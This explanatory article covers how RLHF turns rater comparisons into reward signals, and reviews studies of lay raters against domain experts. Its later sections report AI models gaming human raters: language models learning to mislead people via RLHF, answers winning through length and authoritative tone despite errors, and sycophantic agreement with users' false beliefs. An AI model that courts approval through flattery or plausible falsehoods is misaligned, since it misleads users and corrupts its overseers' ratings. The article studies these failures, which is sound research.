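# Lay raters and domain experts in training language models on human preferences

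## How do human judgements train a language model, and whose judgements are they?

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. That alone does not make it a good assistant, so people then compare the model's answers, and developers tune the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. This second stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the people who compare the answers have no training in most of the subjects that come up.

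Suppose a user writes: "My blood pressure has been normal for three months, so I don't need the tablets any more. How do I come off them?" For most patients this reasoning is wrong, because the readings are normal only while the tablets are working. One answer congratulates the user and gives a two-week schedule for reducing the dose. Another points out the mistake, warns that the pressure will probably rise again, and advises the user to see a doctor before changing anything. A cardiologist would find it easy to choose between them. A rater without medical training sees one answer that does what the user asked and another that disagrees with the user, and may have only a few minutes to decide.

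### From a choice to a training signal

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used such choices to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. This model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of which customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons (judgements of which of two answers to the same prompt is better) and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking is a quick way to collect many comparisons.

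Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, for reasons of cost. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists aggregation, for instance by majority vote, as a step in the standard pipeline when several people judge the same output. With one judgement there is nothing to aggregate, so a mistaken choice enters the data with no others to outvote it.

The next step turns choices into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which each answer has a score r and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

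```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))
```

If the answer that agrees with the blood-pressure patient has a score of 1.5 and the answer that corrects the patient has 0.5, the difference is 1. The formula then gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about a 73% chance that raters will choose the agreeing answer. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores would give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the result, because the difference would stay the same.

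Training runs this calculation backwards, from the choices to the scores that make them most probable. If 73 of 100 raters pick the agreeing answer, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about one point in its favour. The calculation ignores the raters' reasons and expertise. The 27 dissenters might all be doctors and nurses, and the other 73 might have no idea how the tablets work, yet the gap would be the same if 100 doctors had split 73 to 27. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) defines the score as a "latent true reward function representing human preferences". "True" here means true to the preferences, so a true score can still favour an answer that is wrong about blood pressure.

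Nobody can collect votes on every answer a model might write, so developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. InstructGPT's reward model was a language model of 6 billion parameters, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number. Training lowers the average of −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's choice. With the scores above, a vote for the agreeing answer adds 0.31 to the total being averaged and a vote for the correction adds 1.31. Each vote for the correction therefore changes the scores more, but the correction will score higher only if it gets enough votes. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other raters.

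Last comes the tuning itself. The language model writes answers to a further set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model:

```
total = reward − β × ln(probability under tuned model / probability under starting model)
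```

The average of the logarithm over the tuned model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so an answer that the tuned model gives 100 times as often as the starting model did loses 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09 points. This is small compared with a one-point lead. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. It does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so it slows movement towards both agreeable falsehoods and good answers.

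Direct preference optimisation, the method of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the separate reward model. Developers define an answer's score as β times the logarithm in the penalty above, put that score into the Bradley-Terry formula, and adjust the language model directly so that the answers raters chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The training signal still comes entirely from the raters' comparisons, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says the method's main downside is that it can learn only from preference data.

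### Who did the judging

In the early experiments of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers and the hired raters often disagreed. They made the same choice 38% of the time on text continuations with a given sentiment and 46% of the time on summaries. Random guessing would have given 25%.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It screened candidates on four things:

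- whether they flagged the same text as sensitive (toxic, sexual, violent, political and so on) as the researchers did;
- whether they ranked answers as the researchers did;
- how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts;
- for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The soft cutoff for agreement with the researchers was 75% on the flagging and the comparisons. None of the four criteria tested subject knowledge. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 53% had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, 37% had a master's degree, and none had a doctorate.

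The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same vendors without screening them, and did not train on their judgements. This group agreed 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that screening made raters more consistent. A rate of 73% is not obviously low. Ouyang and colleagues point out that in earlier work on summaries the researchers agreed with each other about as often, and many pairs of answers are close in quality.

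Two of OpenAI's instructions matter more for the blood-pressure case. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, but a rater may not realise that a question about stopping tablets needs expertise, because it looks like an everyday question. OpenAI also told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, though it reversed that order for the final evaluations. A rater following the training instructions therefore had some excuse for preferring the tapering schedule.

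For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers hold their own conversations with a model and choose between two responses at every turn. Most of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, and the rest from Upwork. The researchers looked at the roughly 20 most prolific MTurk workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They conjectured that people who write well also judge well. They did not select workers for agreement with their own judgements. When they measured that agreement afterwards on about 320 comparisons, it was only about 63%, while chance would give 50%.

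They also had crowdworkers review each other's conversations, but found that agreement was a poor guide to quality. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between two responses is harder on those topics. Using agreement as a quality filter would therefore tend to remove these workers.

Bai and colleagues gave workers detailed instructions to check specific claims and not to reward falsehoods, but acknowledged that they did not expect much checking. Workers often preferred responses with broken web links, even though clicking a link is one of the easiest checks to make. In a survey of 28 of the regular workers, 57% had a college degree and 14% a graduate or professional one.

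Some of the disagreement in preference data has little to do with raters' knowledge. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time when they judged only helpfulness and 66.5% when they judged only safety, but 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. Raters who see the same facts can still disagree about how much weight to give helpfulness and safety.

OpenAI's 75% cutoff and Anthropic's 63% are not directly comparable because, Coyne argues, the two projects gave their raters different jobs. OpenAI's contractors were hired to extend the researchers' own judgement to cases the researchers had no time for, so agreement with the researchers was the right measure. Anthropic mostly let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and treated their choices as independent evidence. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, describes agreement with experts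 as a standard way to screen raters, but both projects measured agreement with AI researchers, who know no more about blood-pressure tablets than other educated people do. A high figure in either project would therefore be little evidence that the raters could judge medical answers.

Judgements come from users as well as paid raters. People who use a chat product can click a thumb up or down under an answer. On Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, users type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Developers have trained reward models on those votes. By 2025–26, developers were also paying working professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and programmers, to judge answers in their own fields.

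### What makes a rater "lay", and what a rating measures

A lay rater is a person who judges a model's answers without training in the subject of the question. Crowdworkers, general contractors and ordinary users are usually lay raters. A domain expert is a person with professional or advanced academic training in that subject. Both terms depend on the question. The cardiologist is a lay rater on capital gains tax, and an InstructGPT contractor with a master's degree in history was a lay rater on the tapering schedule.

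The quality of a judgement depends on the rater's time as well as their credentials, though. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word pieces). Panels of three to five people had settled the correct answers without a time limit, while the study's raters had the same passages and three minutes. A degree doesn't make up for that difference, and a lay rater with an afternoon and a good reference work may well beat a hurried specialist on some questions.

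It can be hard to tell whether raters lack domain knowledge or time. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 crowdworkers assess 900 responses from AI assistants. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.32, while agreement between OpenAI's o3 model and the workers' average was 0.58. When the researchers reviewed cases where o3 and the workers differed, they tended to side with o3. They guessed that the workers had lacked either domain knowledge or time, but the study cannot separate the two. Because o3 was the researchers' own automated judge, their siding with it is weak evidence that the workers were wrong.

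What a rater lacks matters because true quality, rated quality and learned reward are easy to confuse but can differ. Wen and colleagues call them oracle reward, human reward and proxy reward, respectively. True quality is what an unhurried panel of experts would conclude. Rated quality is what the actual raters say. Learned reward is what the reward model predicts they would say, and the tuning step uses only this. In the blood-pressure case, the panel prefers the correction, 73 of 100 raters prefer the agreeing answer, and the reward model scores the agreeing answer one point higher. The reward model has made no error, because it has correctly predicted its raters' preference.

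More comparisons from the same kind of rater will bring learned reward closer to rated quality, so the reward model will also reproduce the raters' mistakes more closely. They will not reduce the gap between rated quality and true quality.

It is often unclear whether a real error came from the ratings or from the reward model. Bai and colleagues gave their reward model a question about how US presidential elections work, with two human-written answers. In one, the writer admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was a fluent account of the Electoral College that gave the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538; 270 is the number needed to win). The reward model scored the fluent answer much higher. Crowdworkers might have preferred it too, in which case the fault lay in the ratings. But the training data contained only model-written answers, and the researchers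 thought the reward model's unfamiliarity with human-written ones might explain the failure, which would put the fault in the reward model.

The same ambiguity affects claims of success. OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and raters who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is good evidence that rated quality improved, and that the improvement did not depend on the particular people whose choices OpenAI had trained on. But both groups came from the same vendors and probably shared many blind spots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the raters who trained it, since a good result shows only that the model has fitted their judgements. To find out how far those judgements are from true quality, researchers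 need to have lay raters and experts judge the same answers.

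## How differently do lay raters and experts judge the same answers?

Machine translation researchers had compared lay and professional raters for years before companies tuned chatbots on ratings. Translation suits the comparison because it has a factual standard. A translation that changes the meaning of the original is wrong, however well it reads, and a professional can point to the wrong words.

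### Crowdworkers and professional translators

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used news articles from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation contest. They had 1,418 short passages in translation from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. Each passage came in ten translations, two or three by people and the rest by machines. Crowdworkers and professional translators saw the original beside the translation, with the rest of the document around it, and gave a score from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). Averaging the published scores gives the following picture:

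| | Human translations | Machine translations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into German, crowdworkers | 5.26 | 5.00 | 0.25 |
| Into German, professionals | 5.03 | 3.68 | 1.35 |
| Into English, crowdworkers | 5.06 | 5.01 | 0.05 |
| Into English, professionals | 4.32 | 3.98 | 0.34 |

(The gaps come from unrounded averages, and the German figures leave out a third, deliberately unusual human translation.)

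Lay raters and professionals gave the human translations into German about the same scores, but the professionals scored the machine translations more than a point lower than the lay raters did.

Scores that differ little between translations can still put them in the right order. For German, crowdworkers and professionals agreed on which system was better in 42 of 45 pairs, counting each human translator as a system. For Chinese into English, they agreed on only 27 of 44 pairs (excluding one the professionals tied), where guessing would give 22. The crowdworkers ranked a machine system first for Chinese into English and one of the two human translators seventh.

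Crowdworkers missed the quality of the third German translation, which linguists had made by rewording an existing one as heavily as they could. It was correct but far from literal. Professionals ranked it above every machine translation, while crowdworkers ranked it fifth.

Inattention could also produce flat scores. But if some crowdworkers judged exactly as the professionals did and the rest gave every translation the same score without reading, about four-fifths of the ratings would have to come from the second group to shrink a gap of 1.35 to 0.25. That seems too many, so crowdworkers probably overlooked real errors as well, though we can't tell from the scores alone how much each cause contributed.

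Professionals also disagree with each other. Freitag and colleagues had a separate pool of professionals mark every error in the same translations, counting most major errors as five points and most minor ones as one. The two professional pools ranked the systems almost identically, but their scores for single passages had a correlation of only about 0.5 (1 would mean the same order). Some of that disagreement comes from the method, since one pool gave an overall score and the other counted errors.

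In 2018 a team claimed that its Chinese–English system matched human translators, based on ratings by bilingual crowdworkers. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation*, tested the claim with two professional translators and three language-technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese. All five ranked the same three translations of 299 sentences, one by a professional and two by machines. On a scale of relative skill, the human translation led the better machine by 1.05 points in the professionals' rankings and by 0.38 in the researchers'. Only the professionals' gap was statistically significant. Agreement was low in both groups, with a kappa of 0.25 for the professionals and 0.13 for the researchers, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement.

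Crowdworkers had done better in older studies. Läubli and colleagues cite one from 2009 in which the pooled judgements of bilingual crowdworkers closely matched those of people who built translation systems. Another, using data from 2012, concluded that crowdworkers could evaluate such systems if researchers controlled the quality of their work. But the systems of that time made cruder mistakes, and their developers were not usually translators. Lay judgement may have been good enough to evaluate those systems but become less useful as translations improved.

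### Chat answers with planted errors

A chat answer has no original to check it against, so Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted the errors themselves. They chose 40 questions that they thought the general public could easily understand, such as how to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of the answer to each question, which they edited by hand where necessary. Some versions were correct, some had factual errors, and some had bad spelling or grammar. Each kind came in lengths of about 50 and 100 words. The major factual errors were obvious, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress.

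On Mechanical Turk, 377 crowdworkers judged all 5,280 comparisons. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged 200 of the same comparisons under the same instructions. Wu and Aji call this second group experts but did not choose them for knowledge of the subjects, so it is more accurate to call them graduates, or better-educated lay raters.

The results are in Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a score for each player. Here each version of the answer is a player and each comparison is a game. Before a game between A and B, the ratings imply an expected score for A, and after it A's rating moves by an amount that depends on the surprise:

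```
expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))
new R(A)            = R(A) + 32 × (actual score − expected score)
```

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If A and B both start at 1000 and A wins, A goes up to 1016 and B drops to 984. If A had started 400 points ahead, its expected score would have been 0.91 and it would have gained only about 3 points for the win. Because the order of games affects the result, Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times with the games shuffled.

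Elo's formula for the expected score is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A one-point difference in reward model scores equals about 174 Elo points. As with reward model scores, only differences between Elo ratings matter, so a rating of 963 is meaningful only in comparison with the other versions' ratings.

When raters gave a single overall verdict, four of the twelve versions came out like this:

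| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 |

Crowdworkers and graduates liked length about equally. Being long gained a correct answer 121 points with crowdworkers and 133 with graduates. But among long answers, being free of major errors was worth 66 points to crowdworkers and 270 to graduates. The extra 50 words therefore outweighed the errors for crowdworkers, who would be expected to favour the long, wrong answer over the short, correct one about 58% of the time, compared with only about 31% for graduates.

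To check whether crowdworkers noticed the errors but cared more about detail, Wu and Aji asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, crowdworkers gave the short answers with several major errors 955 and the short correct ones 963. That gap gives the correct answers an expected score of 51%, close to a coin toss. A preference for detail cannot explain this result, because the two versions were about the same length and the question was only about accuracy.

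The graduates' ratings are less precise because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons. Kappa between crowdworkers and graduates was only 0.08, but it was also only 0.09 between graduates and GPT-4 acting as a judge, so the low agreement doesn't show a problem specific to the crowdworkers. Wu and Aji don't report how often the graduates agreed with one another. GPT-4's age matters less than usual here because the researchers planted and checked the errors. A current model's mistakes would probably be harder to spot than errors like the ten cups of coffee.

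### How far experts agree on long answers

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in seven fields through Upwork. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in their field and some experience working in it. The experts compared pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and wrote a paragraph explaining each choice. Some pairs matched a popular human answer with one by GPT-3, a model now several generations old, and others matched a popular human answer with a less popular one.

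Kappa was 0.65 in history, 0.52 in biology, 0.50 in physics and 0.40 in economics. Chemistry, law and technology had one expert each, so there was nobody to agree with. What a kappa of 0.5 means depends on how often two people would agree by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

If raters pick each of two options about equally often, they agree by chance 50% of the time, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two experts agree on 75% of pairs. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about as often, though they judged other questions.

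Agreement of 75% between experts limits how well one expert's choices can serve as an answer key. Suppose every pair has one right verdict and two experts miss it independently and equally often. Each must then be right about 85% of the time to agree on 75% of pairs, so a perfect lay rater judged against one expert would seem wrong on about 15% of pairs. Xu and colleagues would object to the premise that every pair has one right verdict, because in their view much of the disagreement came from experts weighing an answer's virtues differently. One expert may value completeness more and another clarity, without either making an error.

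Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) collected judgements from three experts per field on 698 Reddit questions, each with a popular human answer and one by the 2023 version of GPT-4. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for full agreement. It averaged 0.36 and ranged from 0.59 in law to 0.01 in physics. The physics figure is far below the kappa of 0.50 above, but it could easily be a result of the small sample, since the researchers calculated agreement on about 15% of the questions, which leaves around 14 in physics.

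Xu and colleagues did not have lay raters judge the answers, but two indirect comparisons are possible. The first uses Reddit votes. The experts preferred the more popular of two human answers 62% of the time on average, with 80% in history and 50% in physics. If votes stand for lay opinion, experts and lay readers agreed somewhat more often than chance. But votes also depend on when someone posted an answer and who saw it, and some voters may have been experts themselves.

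In the other comparison, Xu and colleagues compared the reasons given in 50 explanations by their experts and 50 by crowdworkers who had judged answers from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that could search the web. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Experts named completeness as a deciding factor 12 times and crowdworkers 6 times, while crowdworkers more often cited conciseness and specific detail. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

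One expert rejected an answer that wrongly assumed blood thinners can break up clots. A lay rater would have trouble catching that sort of mistake without looking it up. But the counts probably exaggerate the contrast between the two groups, because they judged different questions and different models. The crowdworkers' explanations were also optional, and the experts wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention everything.

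### Medical and legal advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, ran three experiments with about 100 online participants each. They took 150 patients' questions from a telemedicine site where doctors write the replies, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians marked each GPT-3 answer as accurate, "maybe" or inaccurate, and the researchers sorted the answers into high accuracy (56%) and low accuracy (44%). In the main experiment, 96 participants each read ten answers without knowing who or what had written them, and imagined that they were the patient:

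| Source of the answer | Called it valid | Trust (1–5) | Would follow it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The participants did trust the low-accuracy answers slightly less than the high-accuracy ones. Still, they accepted 87% of answers that physicians had doubts about, and said they were about as likely to follow them as a doctor's advice. (The differences in willingness to follow were not statistically significant.)

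Participants who called a "low accuracy" answer valid were not necessarily wrong, because an answer fell into that class if one physician accepted it and the other three said "maybe". The physicians may also have been too severe. When three of the original four compared GPT-3's answers with the doctors' and knew which was which, they rated GPT-3's much lower for accuracy, but six other physicians who did not know the source saw no significant difference. Some of the apparent gap between lay and expert opinion may therefore be due to the experts' suspicion of machines. GPT-3 is also long obsolete, so its 44% does not show how often current models give doubtful medical advice.

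A study with newer models put both groups before exactly the same answers. For Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers by three 2025 models to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The raters did not know which model had written what, and each rated all 90 answers. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness, harm and other professional concerns, while the laypeople rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and actionability (whether the advice gave clear steps to take). Average scores, out of 5, were:

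| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Lay: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Afolabi and colleagues' description of the lay ratings as showing little separation between the models fits the trust scores but not the actionability scores. The best and worst models are 0.15 apart on trust and 0.71 apart on actionability, compared with 0.54 on the physicians' accuracy scores. The actionability scores rank the models in the same order as the physicians' scores, while the scores for ease of understanding reverse that order, perhaps because fuller answers are harder to read. A developer could therefore reach different conclusions about these models depending on which question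 the same ten people answered. The lay raters were not asked whether the answers were correct, so the study cannot show how often laypeople would have misjudged that.

The study is also very small, with 30 questions, five physicians and ten laypeople. The reliability of the averaged scores was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the laypeople. The standard correction for panel size gives about 0.16 for a single physician and 0.09 for a single layperson, both low. Across the questions, lay trust correlated with the physicians' accuracy scores at 0.03 for ChatGPT, 0.12 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. With ratings this noisy, the correlation would be only about 0.5 even if the two panels' underlying judgments agreed perfectly. Gemini's figure is close to that limit, while the other two are low. The study is too small to explain the difference or to give confidence that it would appear again.

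In the experiments reported in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), lay participants who did not know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on lawyers' advice. The model's advice was harder to read, scoring 72 on a standard index of difficulty against 57 for the lawyers', so simpler wording doesn't explain the preference. However, willingness to act on advice doesn't measure whether it is legally sound. A person might reasonably prefer a clear recommendation to a hedged one, and a lawyer would have to assess both to tell whether that choice was a mistake. The lawyers also had to answer each legal problem in one paragraph, which they don't normally do.

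### Training, time and pay

Lay raters in these studies seldom reversed the experts' order. More often their scores favored the same answers but by much smaller margins, so other features could decide the choice, as length did for Wu and Aji's crowdworkers. On some questions lay raters did as well as experts. They ranked German translations almost as professionals did, and ten laypeople ranked three medical models for actionability in the same order that physicians ranked them for accuracy. On other questions, such as whether a patient can understand an answer, there is no obvious reason to prefer a physician's opinion.

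How much of the flatness comes from a lack of training is harder to establish, because the groups differed in other ways too:

| Study | Same answers? | Same question? | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues | Yes | Yes | One crowd rating per passage, three professional ones |
| Läubli and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only five raters in all |
| Wu and Aji | For 200 of 5,280 pairs | Yes | "Experts" had degrees but no special knowledge of the subjects |
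| Xu and colleagues | No | Broadly | Different models; crowdworkers had source documents |
| Shekar and colleagues | Yes | No | Some physicians knew the source |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Yes | No | Ten laypeople, five physicians |

Only the two translation studies had trained and untrained people answer the same question about the same material. Neither study concerns chat answers or was designed to separate the effect of training from the effects of time or pay.

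The time raters spend could matter a great deal. Xu and colleagues' experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Wu and Aji's graduates took about two minutes per comparison, while their crowdworkers could submit after only 20 seconds. Pay is a less likely explanation for the experts' care, at least for Xu and colleagues, who paid $3.25 a question. This is equivalent to $6.50 to $13 an hour, which is low for professional work.

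Experts' judgments also depend on how much of the text they see. In another experiment, Läubli and colleagues had professional translators compare human and machine translations for faithfulness to the original. When they saw single sentences, they chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, which was not a significant difference. When they saw whole articles, they chose the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%. The raters' training was the same in both conditions, but some errors were visible only in context.

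A cleaner test for chat answers would vary raters' expertise and time separately. Doctors and laypeople would judge whether the same medical answers were correct, all at the same hourly rate. In each group, some would have three minutes and others would have an hour and a reference work. An independent panel with no time limit would decide which answers were correct. If the laypeople with an hour did nearly as well as the doctors, developers could improve their labels by paying for more time; otherwise, they would need raters who already knew the subject.

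## Why do lay raters reward flattery and plausible errors?

A rater who overlooks the mistake in the tapering schedule still has to choose an answer, and will choose it for some other reason. A simple model shows how the two steps combine. Suppose a rater spots the error with probability d and then always rejects the agreeing answer. A rater who misses the error picks the agreeing answer with probability 0.8, because it reads more smoothly and does what the user asked. The chance that the wrong answer wins is then:

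```
P(wrong answer wins) = (1 − d) × 0.8
```

The values of d below are invented and the results are only illustrative. The last column comes from the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Rater | d | Wrong answer wins | Wrong answer's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried lay rater | 0.25 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Doctor | 0.875 | 10% | −2.20 |

The wrong answer loses its majority once d passes 0.375. The 73% vote in the original example would require d to be only about 0.09.

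The wrong answer wins only if raters who miss the error also tend to prefer that answer. If they chose at random, the 0.8 would become 0.5 and the wrong answer could never get more than half the votes. If most raters share the preference, adding raters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. At d = 0.25, a majority of five independent raters picks it 68% of the time, compared with 60% for one rater.

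The model leaves out raters who notice the error but still choose the answer that agrees with the user, as a contractor following OpenAI's instructions to put helpfulness first might have done.

### Checking costs more than reading

Reading an answer about blood pressure takes seconds. Checking it takes a search and some judgement about which sources to believe, so a rater in a hurry may go by how the answer sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much the sound matters. They used hidden instructions to make language models answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and had crowdworkers mark the factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, they and the crowdworkers found factual errors in these shares of the answers:

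| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Hosking and colleagues found errors in the authoritative answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked errors in the authoritative answers less than a third as often as in the cautious ones. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught at most 57% of the wrong cautious answers and 9% of the wrong authoritative ones. These upper limits are rough because the researchers' percentages appear to rest on only 50 to 60 answers per tone. The researchers also acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased.

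The researchers had no special training in the subjects, which came from news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They were more careful, so this gap probably has more to do with effort than expertise. The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

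The raters were also paying attention. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer to a different question, and crowdworkers gave it the lower mark over 97% of the time. But they also marked these answers as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make an answer's facts less true. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression first, which then affects how they judge each kind of error.

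Other crowdworkers gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. In the experiment on tone, overall scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded. This alone doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since raters may also perceive a good answer as more assertive.

Programmers have an advantage over most raters because they can run an answer to see whether it works. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), 12 programmers compared accepted answers from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. All 12 ran some of the code, and several also searched the web. They still failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time, especially when checking meant running code or reading long documentation.

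When Kabir and colleagues asked why, seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relationship between knowing the topic and catching the errors. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a real one.

The programmers chose the human answer 65% of the time and gave human answers higher average marks for correctness (4.41 against 3.21). But 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained errors. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often current models would mislead programmers.

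Length also affects ratings, and it is easier to measure than tone. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that the answers raters chose were generally longer than the ones they rejected. Ten commonly used reward models also scored GPT-4's answers lower as they became more concise. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tuned language models with a reward that depended only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary RLHF in the three settings they tried. They attribute the length bias mostly to the reward models, which easily pick it up from the ratings, so the raters' own preference for length may have been fairly weak.

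A preference for longer answers is often reasonable, and becomes a problem mainly when raters can't tell whether the extra sentences are true. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for detail. Wu and Aji's graduates favoured longer answers about as much as the crowdworkers did. Correcting for length can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which two such corrections made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

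### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view when it is false or unsound. Raters who are also the users have an obvious reason to reward it. In the data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, crowdworkers chose between replies to their own messages.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 of those comparisons. GPT-4 judged which answer in each pair had more of each of 23 features, such as being truthful, polite, authoritative or in line with the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices:

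```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−S)),   S = α1 × φ1 + α2 × φ2 + … + α23 × φ23
```

Each φ is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in scores split into 23 parts. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices the researchers had held back for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, correctly predicted about 72%, so the 23 features captured most of what could be predicted.

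Even the strongest feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by only about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal, so the regression doesn't show that they generally preferred flattery to truth. GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful, so if a false answer fooled both GPT-4 and the raters, the analysis would have counted the raters' choice as a preference for truth.

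Sharma and colleagues tested the conflict between agreement and truth more directly with 266 common misconceptions. About half came from a set of trick questions and a podcast on health myths, and GPT-4 suggested the rest. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Anthropic's Claude 2 model thought each was to be true. "Climate change is a hoax" was in the easiest group and "it is dangerous to wake a sleepwalker" in the hardest. For each misconception they prepared three replies to a user who believed it:

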